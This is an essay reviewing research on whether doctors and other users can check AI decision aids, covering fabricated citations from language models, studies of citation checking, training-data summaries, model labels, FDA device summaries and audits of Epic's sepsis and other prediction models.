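In the United States, software that advises doctors can escape device regulation only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models fail this condition for three reasons:

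- The real basis of an answer is a calculation of probabilities, word by word, which nobody can display as a chain of reasons. A rationale that the same model writes afterwards is just another output.
- When a model cites sources, it may have invented them, or they may be real but not support the claim. A doctor can't tell which without reading each one.
- The model usually presents one confident recommendation and hides how uncertain it is.

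Xu is right that a rationale is another output, but the first reason assumes a stricter condition than the FDA sets. In the FDA's guidance, a program that ranks cancer drugs meets the condition because doctors can read the studies behind the ranking, whether or not they can follow the program's calculations. If the basis for a recommendation had to be the calculation itself, hardly any neural network could meet the condition.

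The second reason is harder to answer. In Xu's invented case, a language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. It cites made-up guideline wording as evidence that the patient doesn't need a lower dose. The hurried doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

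The real prescribing information halves the dose if a patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 or more. This patient meets all three. The doctor could have found the error only by opening the real document, which would have taken a minute or two and required no knowledge of how the model works.

### Checking the sources instead

That possibility is the main reply to Xu. A developer can have a language model search trusted documents, answer from the passages it retrieves, and cite them. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* describes systems that use guideline text this way as more transparent and easier to verify. One such product, Prof Valmed, searches a curated database of guidelines and published literature. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, it became the first language model to receive European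 certification as a moderate-risk medical device in 2025.

If a passage supports a recommendation, the doctor can verify the claim directly, as Fok and Weld's user traces a path through a maze. She doesn't need to know whether the model used the passage, so the rationale's faithfulness matters much less. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports from other researchers' work that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage, a difficulty that direct verification also avoids.

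But the sources often don't exist or don't support the claim. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test in neurocritical care, 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok were fabricated. Many of the fabricated references had plausible authors, journals and page numbers. The literature-review paper cites a 2025 study in which the cited sources didn't support about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o, an older model, even when it could search the web.

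#### Retrieved passages and generated explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 members of the public answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. The study compared three ways to check them: reading the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation.

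| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row is an estimate from the two above it. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, then

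share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 + (share accepted − share judged correctly) / 0.6

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with generated explanations were much worse at catching errors but made up for it by accepting nearly all the right answers. People with the three paragraphs caught the most errors but rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with generated explanations.

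Part of the harm may have come from the instructions, which gave participants good reason to trust the explanations as an independent check. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually asked that model to justify the answer, though for some wrong answers it explained the mistake instead.

#### Doctors reading citations

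Doctors answered more accurately after seeing a language model's advice with citations, but not when the advice was wrong and the citations looked good. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

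Their ratings of the passages were useful on average. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. The trouble appears in the cases where the doctor and the model disagreed:

| | Doctor saw at least one supporting passage | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
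| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

No passage could have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think doctors confused passages about the right disease or drug with passages that established the answer. The apixaban patient's doctor could make the same mistake if the model cited a real page that gives the standard dose but not the criteria for lowering it.

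The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly vary the quality of the citations. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to think the citations supported the model's. The study also had no group without citations, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from doctors reconsidering their answers.

However, the conditions favoured careful checking. Doctors had to rate every passage before they could continue, the software highlighted relevant sentences, and the study used only questions for which the software had classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient. In ordinary use, people may not check the sources at all. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which participants rarely clicked on source links. The paper's own experiment gives some support for citations. According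 to the false-trust paper's summary, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Citations are therefore a better basis for review than generated rationales, provided the doctor reads them closely enough to see what they establish. But they only work for claims that someone has written down, such as the dose of apixaban in a guideline. A language model that predicts whether a particular patient will deteriorate tonight or a borrower will default can cite only general evidence, because no document can confirm the prediction.

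### What public summaries reveal about training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must include:

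- the types of data, such as text or images, with the amount of each in one of three very broad ranges
- the main public data sets, and a more general account of licensed and other private data
- for data taken from websites, the period of collection and the sites that make up the top 10% by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether the developer used data from its own users or text generated by other models
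- how the developer dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content.

A doctor could learn from this whether the data included a large archive of medical journals and roughly when the developer collected it, but not how much of the text was medical, because developers don't have to disclose the exact mix. They also don't have to describe the documents a model searches when it answers, although according to the notice these may strongly influence the output. If another company adapts the model for hospitals and becomes legally responsible for the result, that company's summary covers only the data it added.

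The European Commission intends the template mainly to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data a developer may have used, enforce their rights. The Commission says the summaries may also help companies that build products on a model assess the diversity of its data, but it doesn't mention a doctor or loan officer deciding about one person. It describes the template as a minimal baseline, so developers can publish more.

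*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The EU's power to enforce the duty to publish these summaries was not due to begin until August 2026, so the count is weak evidence of how many exist now.

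Even a complete list of the training texts would rarely show whether a language model suits a clinic. The deterioration model learned from patients whom the hospital could count by age, illness and outcome. A language model learns from journal articles, forum posts and much else, and its performance on children's cases is hard to predict from the number of texts about children. Its performance also depends on the instructions and documents that the hospital's supplier adds.

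Test results for the task are more informative than a list of websites. A children's clinic, for example, could learn from an evaluation cited by Xu, in which a general-purpose language model got about 83% of paediatric case challenges wrong. Such cases tend to be difficult, however, and newer models may do better.

The summary can still help users design a test. A model's training data may include published exam questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. To guard against this, Chanda and colleagues used a second set of questions based on case reports first made public in 2025 or later, after the training data of every model they tested ended. A hospital that knows when its supplier's training data end can do the same with its own recent cases.

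## What users say they need, from interviews and design studies

Many clinicians tell researchers that they want to know which patients a decision aid was trained on. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. The experts had developed AI for healthcare or helped hospitals introduce it. All the clinicians worked in academic or specialist hospitals and had some experience of AI, five of them with prediction models.

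The researchers first asked what information people received about such tools and what they would like to receive. They then showed everyone three documents about the same model, one at a time, and asked for comments on each.

Most participants said a clinician should be able to compare the patient in front of her with the training patients. At first they put this in general terms, such as where the data came from and whether the patients resembled local ones. They became more specific when they saw a document based on TRIPOD-AI, a checklist of what researchers should report when they publish a prediction model. It had a section on class imbalance, which usually means that some outcomes are much rarer than others in the training data. One clinician looked at it and asked whether a model built only on N1 patients would suit an N2 patient. (The numbers describe how far a cancer has spread to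 nearby lymph nodes.)

The AI experts mentioned class imbalance before they saw the document. The clinicians recognised its importance only when they saw an example, so a study that just asked them what they wanted might have missed it.

Clinicians also wanted to know which patients the developers had left out. One cited pregnant women and people with a body mass index over 30 as examples, and said that doctors lose sight of such limits in daily work. Another wanted the number of training patients, to estimate how good the model was. That number is only a rough guide, because it doesn't show who the patients were.

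### What clinicians found unclear or unnecessary

The section on class imbalance was also one of the hardest to read. Clinicians found it too technical and suggested a table, a graph or an interactive display. They complained about developers' jargon in general and asked for terms they knew from their medical training, such as "false positives".

Clinicians had similar trouble with measures of performance. They knew what an AUC was but often couldn't tell what it meant for a decision. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still be bad if its balance between misses and false alarms doesn't suit the question. Another could work out what each measure meant but not whether the result was good. The clinicians wanted to know when a prediction was good enough to base a treatment on, which depends on both the model and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

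Participants were glad that the documents listed limitations and inappropriate uses, but many of the experts said that developers usually fill in these sections too vaguely. One explained that a developer without much clinical background can't easily judge which limits matter. Mingels and colleagues describe a tool called INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment. It led to unsuitable recommendations when people used it to choose a patient's first treatment. A clear sentence about the tool's purpose might have prevented this problem of model fit.

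Some experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside its intended group, or at least to show a pop-up warning. Clinicians were divided on both ideas. Some expected colleagues to ignore the pop-ups, and one argued that doctors should judge for themselves because some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Even for such a patient, the prediction may not be safe, because a model that takes age as an input and was trained only on people under 70 has to extrapolate for anyone who is 72.

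Few clinicians wanted to read everything. One said that people rarely look at references, and others thought that if they read the TRIPOD-AI document, they might as well read the whole scientific paper. Participants liked the model card least. They most liked the first page of a shorter document called Model Facts, but said it lacked the number of training patients, the class balance and the reasons for excluding people, all of which they considered essential.

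None of the study's four main themes was about why a model gives a particular output. Clinicians may still find such reasons useful. All three documents described the model as a whole, which may have steered the conversation towards its data and performance.

### How needs change after adoption

Earlier studies found more interest in reasons. For their 2020 question bank, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers at IBM about the questions their products' users asked. The designers often ranked "why this output?" among the most important questions, and said people asked it after a surprising result. Users then usually want to know why the model didn't give the answer they expected, and a list of influential inputs may not tell them. One designer described a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. It could show that it predicted poor sales for a pair of jeans because of their boot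 cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better.

People asked about training data mostly when they were starting to use a system or deciding whether to adopt it. They asked about the number of cases, possible biases, missing data and whether the developer had covered important groups. One designer said people settle these questions early on, while other questions come up from day to day.

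The Dutch clinicians wanted information about the training data during consultations too. The two findings are compatible if the early questions are about a hospital's patients in general and the later ones are about the patient being seen.

Jin and colleagues (2021) found the same interest in individual comparisons when they interviewed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area in 2019. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, predict their risk of diabetes, choose a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. They then chose among cards that showed different kinds of explanation. One card showed how the predicted outcome was distributed in the training data. Some people wanted to find their own place in that distribution, including one who wondered why a person with a family history of diabetes would have a predicted risk of only 10%.

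Others misread the card even after the researchers had explained it. Some thought the curve showed how an input affected the prediction. So a developer could give users the information they ask for, in a common kind of chart, and still mislead them.

The most recent of these studies covers the widest range of people. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, report interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including doctors, hospital managers, IT staff and software companies. The formal analysis used only the interviews from one German site, and the other sites then checked the results against their own. From the interviews, the researchers compiled a list of questions that users want developers to answer:

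| Study | Whom the researchers asked | About data | About reasons | About performance and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 20 designers, about their users | Sample size, bias and gaps, mainly before regular use | Why this output and not the expected one | What kinds of mistakes it makes, and whether it is good enough for the task |
| Jin and colleagues | 32 laypeople | How much data there was, and where they themselves would fall in it | Mainly when they disagreed with the output | How often it is wrong, and whether it works for minority groups |
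| Mingels and colleagues | 8 clinicians and 8 AI experts | Origin, size, balance and exclusions | Not a main theme | Misses and false alarms, and when not to use it |
| Goerss and colleagues | 55 people in and around hospitals | Who was in the training and test data | Which inputs or image areas the model relied on | Accuracy, limitations and possible misuse |

All four groups wanted to know about the data and the model's limits, though the designers could only report what they thought their users needed. The IBM designers repeatedly ranked performance last, while the Dutch clinicians treated it as essential, but both groups disliked single figures that did not help with a decision. The designers also worried that accuracy on test data might differ from the accuracy users would experience.

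Laypeople sometimes wanted accuracy figures instead of reasons. One participant in Jin and colleagues' study said that people without medical knowledge couldn't judge an explanation of a diabetes prediction, so the accuracy figure would be enough. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' proof. Doctors know the task, so it makes sense for them to ask for reasons that would be of little use to their patients.

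After adoption, people also have less patience for general information. One layperson thought that users should learn a system's overall performance before they start, but another complained that this information didn't explain a particular result. Designers of medical products told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted. Participants in the Dutch and German interviews proposed similar solutions, in which the screen shows a short summary and users can get more details if they want them. A urologist asked for a "More Information" button to use when a result looked doubtful, but this wouldn't help a doctor who finds a wrong result convincing.

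### When users don't want to see the training examples

An interest in the training population doesn't imply an interest in individual training records. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked people about training data attribution, which names the examples that most influenced an output. Researchers usually define the influence of one training example on the model's result for one case as

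influence = error on the case without the example − error on the case with it

If the model's error rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when developers retrain it without one patient's record, that record has an influence of 0.3, meaning that including it reduced the error. A negative influence means that the record increased the error, perhaps because its label was wrong. Calculating influence exactly would require retraining the model once for every record, so most research in the field has gone into faster approximations.

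In 2023 the researchers interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in healthcare, human resources, telecommunications and other industries. Six developed models and four used them. None had heard of training data attribution. The developers spent much of their time looking for faults in data, such as wrong labels, missing values and outdated records, and could see how the method might help. The users were generally not interested in training data. They took the system's suggestions when they were useful, and otherwise ignored them or reported a fault. One user of a health prediction model wanted to understand more, but was too busy to check how the model behaved.

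This is weak evidence about doctors because there were only four users, two of whom worked in personnel and used chatbots. But the difference between the groups makes sense. A developer who finds a wrongly labelled record can correct it and retrain the model, whereas a doctor can't, and the record alone doesn't tell her whether the model suits her patient. Users told Nguyen and colleagues that their main difficulty was knowing how far to trust a system, and some feared misusing it because they knew too little about it.

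In 2024 the researchers surveyed 31 developers, who each looked for the cause of a mistake in a bird-recognition app and in a credit-scoring app. A mock-up let them see up to ten influential training examples, and they clearly preferred to see all ten. They had no clear preference between seeing the effect of removing an example, relabelling it or giving it more weight, and chose according to what they thought had gone wrong. The usual definition of influence, which removes one example at a time, therefore doesn't match what many developers want.

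### One-page labels

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Model Facts document that the Dutch participants liked began at Duke University. A team had built a model to predict, on admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss treatment goals early with high-risk patients. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

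The team recognized the danger only when they remembered the pneumonia model and its asthmatic patients. A patient's low predicted risk of death could similarly depend on care that she would lose if doctors used the prediction to keep her out of intensive care. External validation had not revealed the problem because the model had performed well at other hospitals.

The team designed a one-page label for doctors who use a model's output, with these sections:

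- the model's name, version and location
- a summary of the model
- how it calculates a risk
- its validation and performance
- uses and directions
- warnings
- other information, including links to publications.

The example label is for a model that predicts sepsis. It warns doctors to use the model only in the kinds of settings where the developers evaluated it. It also warns them not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically.

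Each hospital that adopts the model is supposed to produce a new label with results from its own patients, much as hospitals publish local figures on which antibiotics still work. These results would be more relevant to a doctor at a rural hospital than the developer's, but someone at the hospital would have to collect them and keep them up to date.

Sendak and colleagues argue that an AUC gives no practical guidance to a doctor who receives an alert. Their example label still includes an AUC, along with the share of alerts that are correct. According to Mingels and colleagues, an earlier study by Frey and colleagues found that people didn't understand the label's table of results.

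Labels for other fields have followed. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for products such as support chatbots. Its eight sections cover identifying information, intended use, warnings, risks and limitations, the model, clinical evidence, accessibility, and privacy. The basic text should be readable for an 11- or 12-year-old because patients will use the label as well as clinicians. Clinicians can open further technical details.

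The mental health label covers gaps in the data more directly than Model Facts does. Developers who fill it in must name any important groups or clinical conditions that are missing, and say whether some users could be harmed by answers that don't reflect their lives. Companies may not volunteer this information. Moon and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the news site STAT, which found that only 7 of 161 AI devices recently cleared by the FDA disclosed the racial make-up of their training data. Developers would be free to ignore the label, and nobody has settled who would check their answers.

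Sendak and colleagues did not test whether their label improves decisions. They wrote that it needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption, and Mingels and colleagues still described it as not thoroughly tested in 2026. Moon and colleagues showed drafts of their label to clinicians and revised it, but left formal tests of whether it improves understanding and decisions to future work.

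Model Facts borrows from the "drug facts" box, a short table of a medicine's benefits and harms that researchers have tested in several randomised trials. Those trials make a short label a reasonable idea, but a drug facts box helps someone choose a medicine, whereas a model label has to help a doctor recognise when an output is unreliable, perhaps weeks after she last read the label.

Moon and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which information about performance, regulatory approval and human oversight could make patients more willing to use medical AI. Higher trust alone wouldn't show that the labels work, because a good label should make patients less willing to use a bad product.

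### Wanting information and using it

People who ask for information don't always intend to check it themselves. One radiologist told Goerss and colleagues that the tools in daily use were all certified and that questioning their validity was other people's job. The radiologist had no time to check them and assumed that someone responsible had approved every icon on the desktop, but also warned against relying on AI too much and said that most radiologists knew nothing about how it works.

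That attitude is reasonable if someone else has done the checking, but Goerss and colleagues think that often nobody has. They say current certification is poorly suited to AI and leaves part of the quality control to users, many of whom believe the hospital or manufacturer has already done it. A data description can't solve this problem if users and the hospital or manufacturer each expect the other to read it.

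Interviews are good at revealing what people ask for, who they think is responsible, and which words and charts they understand. For example, the misread card in Jin and colleagues' study is direct evidence that the chart needed work. But interviews can't show whether users would catch a model's errors, because participants in these studies didn't have to decide whether to accept real outputs that included wrong ones.

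People who agree to an interview may also be unrepresentative of users. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and 18 did not take part, eight of them citing lack of time. A company director told Goerss and colleagues that invitations to discuss AI tend to attract head physicians and researchers instead of the emergency staff who would use a tool every day. Requests for detailed documentation may therefore come disproportionately from people with time to read it.

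*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to observing behaviour. The researchers held workshops with 12 people who had graded university work, half in computer science and half in psychology. Each participant received sample solutions and 82 answers that a language model had graded, and had 20 minutes to look for grading mistakes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

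Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient, and some felt bored, frustrated or useless. Afterwards they discussed better methods, such as looking only at students who had narrowly failed, and then designed screens with confidence scores, the reasons for a grade, highlighted passages and a clearer description of the overseer's task.

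The workshops can't show whether seeing the AI's reasons would have stopped people from regrading, because nobody did the task with those reasons on the screen. The regrading appears to support the argument that an overseer who sees only outputs has to redo the task or defer, and one participant said that knowing so little about the system made it hard to concentrate on overseeing it. But another blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits. Two groups removed the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, a simpler change than adding reasons, and expected that to help.

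Some requests might have made oversight worse. Participants in two groups wanted a friendlier AI and designed a chatbot with a human name and a penguin that danced when a student wrote a good answer. Faas and colleagues warn that such features may make people rely on the system too much. Confidence scores carry a similar risk. Some of the laypeople in Jin and colleagues' study were ready to give up their own judgement when the AI disagreed with them and seemed very certain.

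To find mistakes, the graders also wanted to check answers given zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and one planned to start with the grades in which the AI had least confidence. Checking students who had narrowly failed makes sense wherever the AI makes its errors, because a single mistake can change whether they pass. The other two strategies work only if the AI's errors are concentrated in those answers, and the graders had no error records with which to check this.

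## What records of deployed systems show

Hospitals have used decision aids long enough to leave a record. That record can show whether developers published the information users need to check an aid, whether users read it, and who discovered the known flaws.

### What the public summaries contain

The FDA's website usually carries a summary of the evidence for each medical device the agency authorises, often prepared by the manufacturer. Several teams have reviewed these summaries for AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 up to August 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*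 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers only the 168 authorised in 2024. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports details that a language model extracted from 1,227 summaries up to July 2025.

| Review | What the summary reported | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Demographic make-up of the people studied | 4.5% |
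| Lin and colleagues | Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Sample size | 46.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | A clinical performance study | 55.9% |
| Windecker and colleagues | A clinical study with information by age group | 13% |
| Almarie and colleagues | Sex of the people studied | 43.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Testing at more than one site | Over 50%, up from 20% |
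| Li and colleagues | Prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of using old records | About 10% throughout |

Reporting has improved from a very low level. Almarie and colleagues put the reporting of race or ethnicity at 15.5%, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023. The rise in testing at several sites is approximate, because the language model's answers to that question matched those of human readers only 86–90% of the time. Among summaries that gave a sample size, Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 people, and a study of that size can provide little evidence about patients over 90.

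Most of the rural hospital's questions about its deterioration aid would also have gone unanswered. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined the public documentation of 14 healthcare AI products. All 14 developers specified the inputs and outputs, but only five said where their training data came from, three said when they collected it, and two said what equipment they used.

Information about a device's data is sometimes missing from its FDA summary but available in journal articles. Researchers at Johns Hopkins studied 24 authorised devices for dementia, most of which measure brain structures. They found external validation data in the FDA summaries of only two devices, but in journal articles about ten. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* adds that for 12 of the devices they found nothing about training or validation data in either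 place.

A developer may have done a study that the summary doesn't mention. The FDA may have seen more than it published, and a manufacturer may tell its customers more. But a doctor needs to be able to find this information to check a device against her own patients. Software exempt from device regulation has no such summary.

### One vendor's model briefs

Hospitals also get documents directly from vendors. Epic Systems, whose record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market, sells hospitals predictive models and describes each one in a "model brief". *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 published guidelines into a list of 220 different items that developers should report. Four reviewers then checked the March 2021 versions of the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models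 against this list.

The briefs contained a median of 39% of the items that applied to them. That figure doesn't mean much on its own, since nobody needs all 220, and Lu and colleagues warn that the items are not interchangeable. The individual items are more informative:

| Item | Briefs that included it |
|---|---|
| What outcome the model predicts | 12 of 12 |
| How staff should use the model | 12 of 12 |
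| AUC | 12 of 12 |
| Summary of the patients in the data | 6 of 12 |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 |
| External validation | 4 of 12 |
| Performance for subgroups | 4 of 12 |
| How much data was missing | 1 of 12 |
| The model's weights | 1 of 12 |
| Confidence intervals | 0 of 12 |

Users could always find out what the model predicted, which matters a great deal for judging whether it fits their goals. They were much less likely to find out whether it would work on their patients. The reviewers gave credit when they were unsure, so a brief could count as describing how to test the model in a new setting even if it only included an instruction for hospitals to contact a support representative about validation.

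After its data scientists discussed an early version of the paper with the researchers, Epic responded by adding confidence intervals and an account of how it filled in missing data. The audit therefore describes the briefs of 2021, and hospitals may get better ones now.

### Whether professionals use the information

These audits count what developers published without measuring whether anyone read it, so they can't test ONC's claim that nobody had shown such documents to be clinically useful.

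In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital dealt with AI tools whose workings they could not see. The radiologists used the tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age.

Radiologists are unusually well placed to question a tool. If it marks a spot on a scan that a radiologist passed over, she can look again and use her training to judge the spot herself, whether or not she knows why the tool marked it. A ward doctor with a sepsis score has nothing comparable to look at, because the sepsis may not have developed yet. But even the radiologist can't tell from the image whose scans the tool was trained on.

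Information about training data is more useful when a hospital is choosing a tool, but clinicians may not be involved in that choice. People whom Goerss and colleagues interviewed said clinicians had so little time that hospitals sometimes left them out of early development and purchasing. Even people who had taken part in purchasing found it hard to reconstruct the process. One hospital's head of IT said that physicians in particular tended to skip the training needed to use AI systems. A description of the data could easily go to a purchasing office that doesn't know what it means for patients, while the doctors who would know never see it.

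### A score that predicted cost

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported a flaw in a widely used score for care management, which gives extra help to patients with serious health needs. The score was meant to identify ill patients, but it predicted the cost of patients' care. According to Almarie and colleagues, it systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were, because spending on patients also depends on their access to care.

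In an invented example, two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and her care costs $12,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and her care costs $7,000. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it will admit the first patient and leave out the second, even if the model predicts costs perfectly.

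As with the deterioration aid, a list of influential inputs would probably not have revealed the problem. A description of the training data by race probably would not have either, since the data could have included plenty of Black patients and still recorded less spending on them. Even test results for each group might have looked good if they measured how well the model predicted cost. Lu and colleagues make the general point that comparing performance across subgroups would not reveal biased outcomes. So the growth in reporting by race since 2019 is welcome, but it does not protect against this flaw.

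A plain statement that the model predicts cost would have let a nurse running the programme ask whether cost was what she cared about. Epic's briefs all stated what their models predict, but of the 11 briefs for which outcome labelling was applicable, only three explained who had labelled the outcomes and how.

To get from that question to the finding, the nurse would also have had to suspect that cost reflects illness less accurately for some patients than for others. She might have noticed a very sick patient with a low score, but one such case could have been an isolated error. Showing that the score was biased required a measure of illness other than cost, for enough Black and white patients to compare the two groups.

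### The sepsis model

Epic offers hospitals a model that raises an alert when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company trains its models on records from a small number of hospitals, and customers can use them as they are or adapt them with their own data. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of the sepsis model, based on three sites.

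Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, set out the other results. Patients developed sepsis in 6.6% of admissions, and at the alert threshold that Wong's team used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. For every 1,000 admissions, that works out at:

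- 22 correct alerts
- 44 patients with sepsis and no alert
- 159 false alarms.

Only about one alert in eight was right, so a nurse would soon have noticed the false alarms without an explanation. Missed cases were more dangerous and much harder for her to notice, and an explanation that comes with an alert can't help with a patient who never triggers one. When a patient without an alert turned out to have sepsis, the nurse might have remembered it, but she couldn't have known that this happened to two in three patients with sepsis.

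If the documentation gave the AUC and the number of sites, she could have thought that three hospitals were not many, which would have been a good reason to want a local test. But she would not have learned from those figures that the AUC at her own hospital was 0.63.

Later tests have mostly produced results similar to those of Wong and colleagues. In a second study at Michigan, published in 2024, the model's AUC was 0.62. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals, where its AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs had the highest rates of sepsis, about 12% of admissions. With only nine hospitals, this could be a coincidence, or the hospitals might have recorded sepsis differently. Patel and colleagues combined all three studies, which covered more than 900,000 admissions, and got an AUC of 0.65.

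They did the same for Epic's other models:

| Epic model | Outside studies | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis model was therefore not typical of everything the company sold, and a developer's figure can hold up well. Outside researchers' choice of patients also explains some of the gaps. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer. The third covered adults aged 65 or over, and the AUC was 0.82.

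A model's performance can vary with where it is used. In a small study of patients receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital, the readmission model had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. The deterioration model's overall AUC matched Epic's figure, but its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale system. A good AUC also didn't guarantee useful alerts. At one threshold in the Yale study, the deterioration model flagged half of the patients who got worse, and 6% of its alerts were correct.

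### What users report

The FDA's database of problems with medical devices is one place where users might record a model's errors. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for the 691 devices they studied, and these concerned only 36 of the devices. Of the reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, some more than once. Most recalls were for software faults, such as flipped images, lost scans or the wrong patient's record appearing on screen.

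People can see faults like these in a single case. A radiologist who opens the wrong patient's scan knows at once that something is wrong. One device in the list was an exception because it was recalled for low sensitivity, which is closer to the sepsis model's problem.

The labels on the reports are also unreliable. Li and colleagues used a language model to recode 1,841 reports and found that many labeled as poor image quality were about broken ultrasound probes. A database of individual incidents can record a device failure, but it is badly suited to recording the problem when a model works as designed and misses two-thirds of its cases.

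### What a hospital can see

The sepsis case supports the view that institutions are better placed than individual users to check representativeness. A hospital has records of patients with and without alerts, while a doctor sees only a small share of these patients and remembers some better than others. The hospital can count how often each group became ill, compare wards, and repeat the test after it buys new equipment.

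The cost case supports that view less well. A hospital that checked the score against its own spending would have found that it worked, because the test used the same wrong outcome as the model. To find the flaw, someone had to ask what the programme was for and then test the score against a measure of illness. The people who run the programme are well placed to ask that question, even if they can't do the analysis. Checking representativeness mostly requires having the data, but a hospital with all the data it needs can still test the score against the wrong outcome.

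Individual users still know things about a patient that aren't in the record, for example that a monitor has slipped off.

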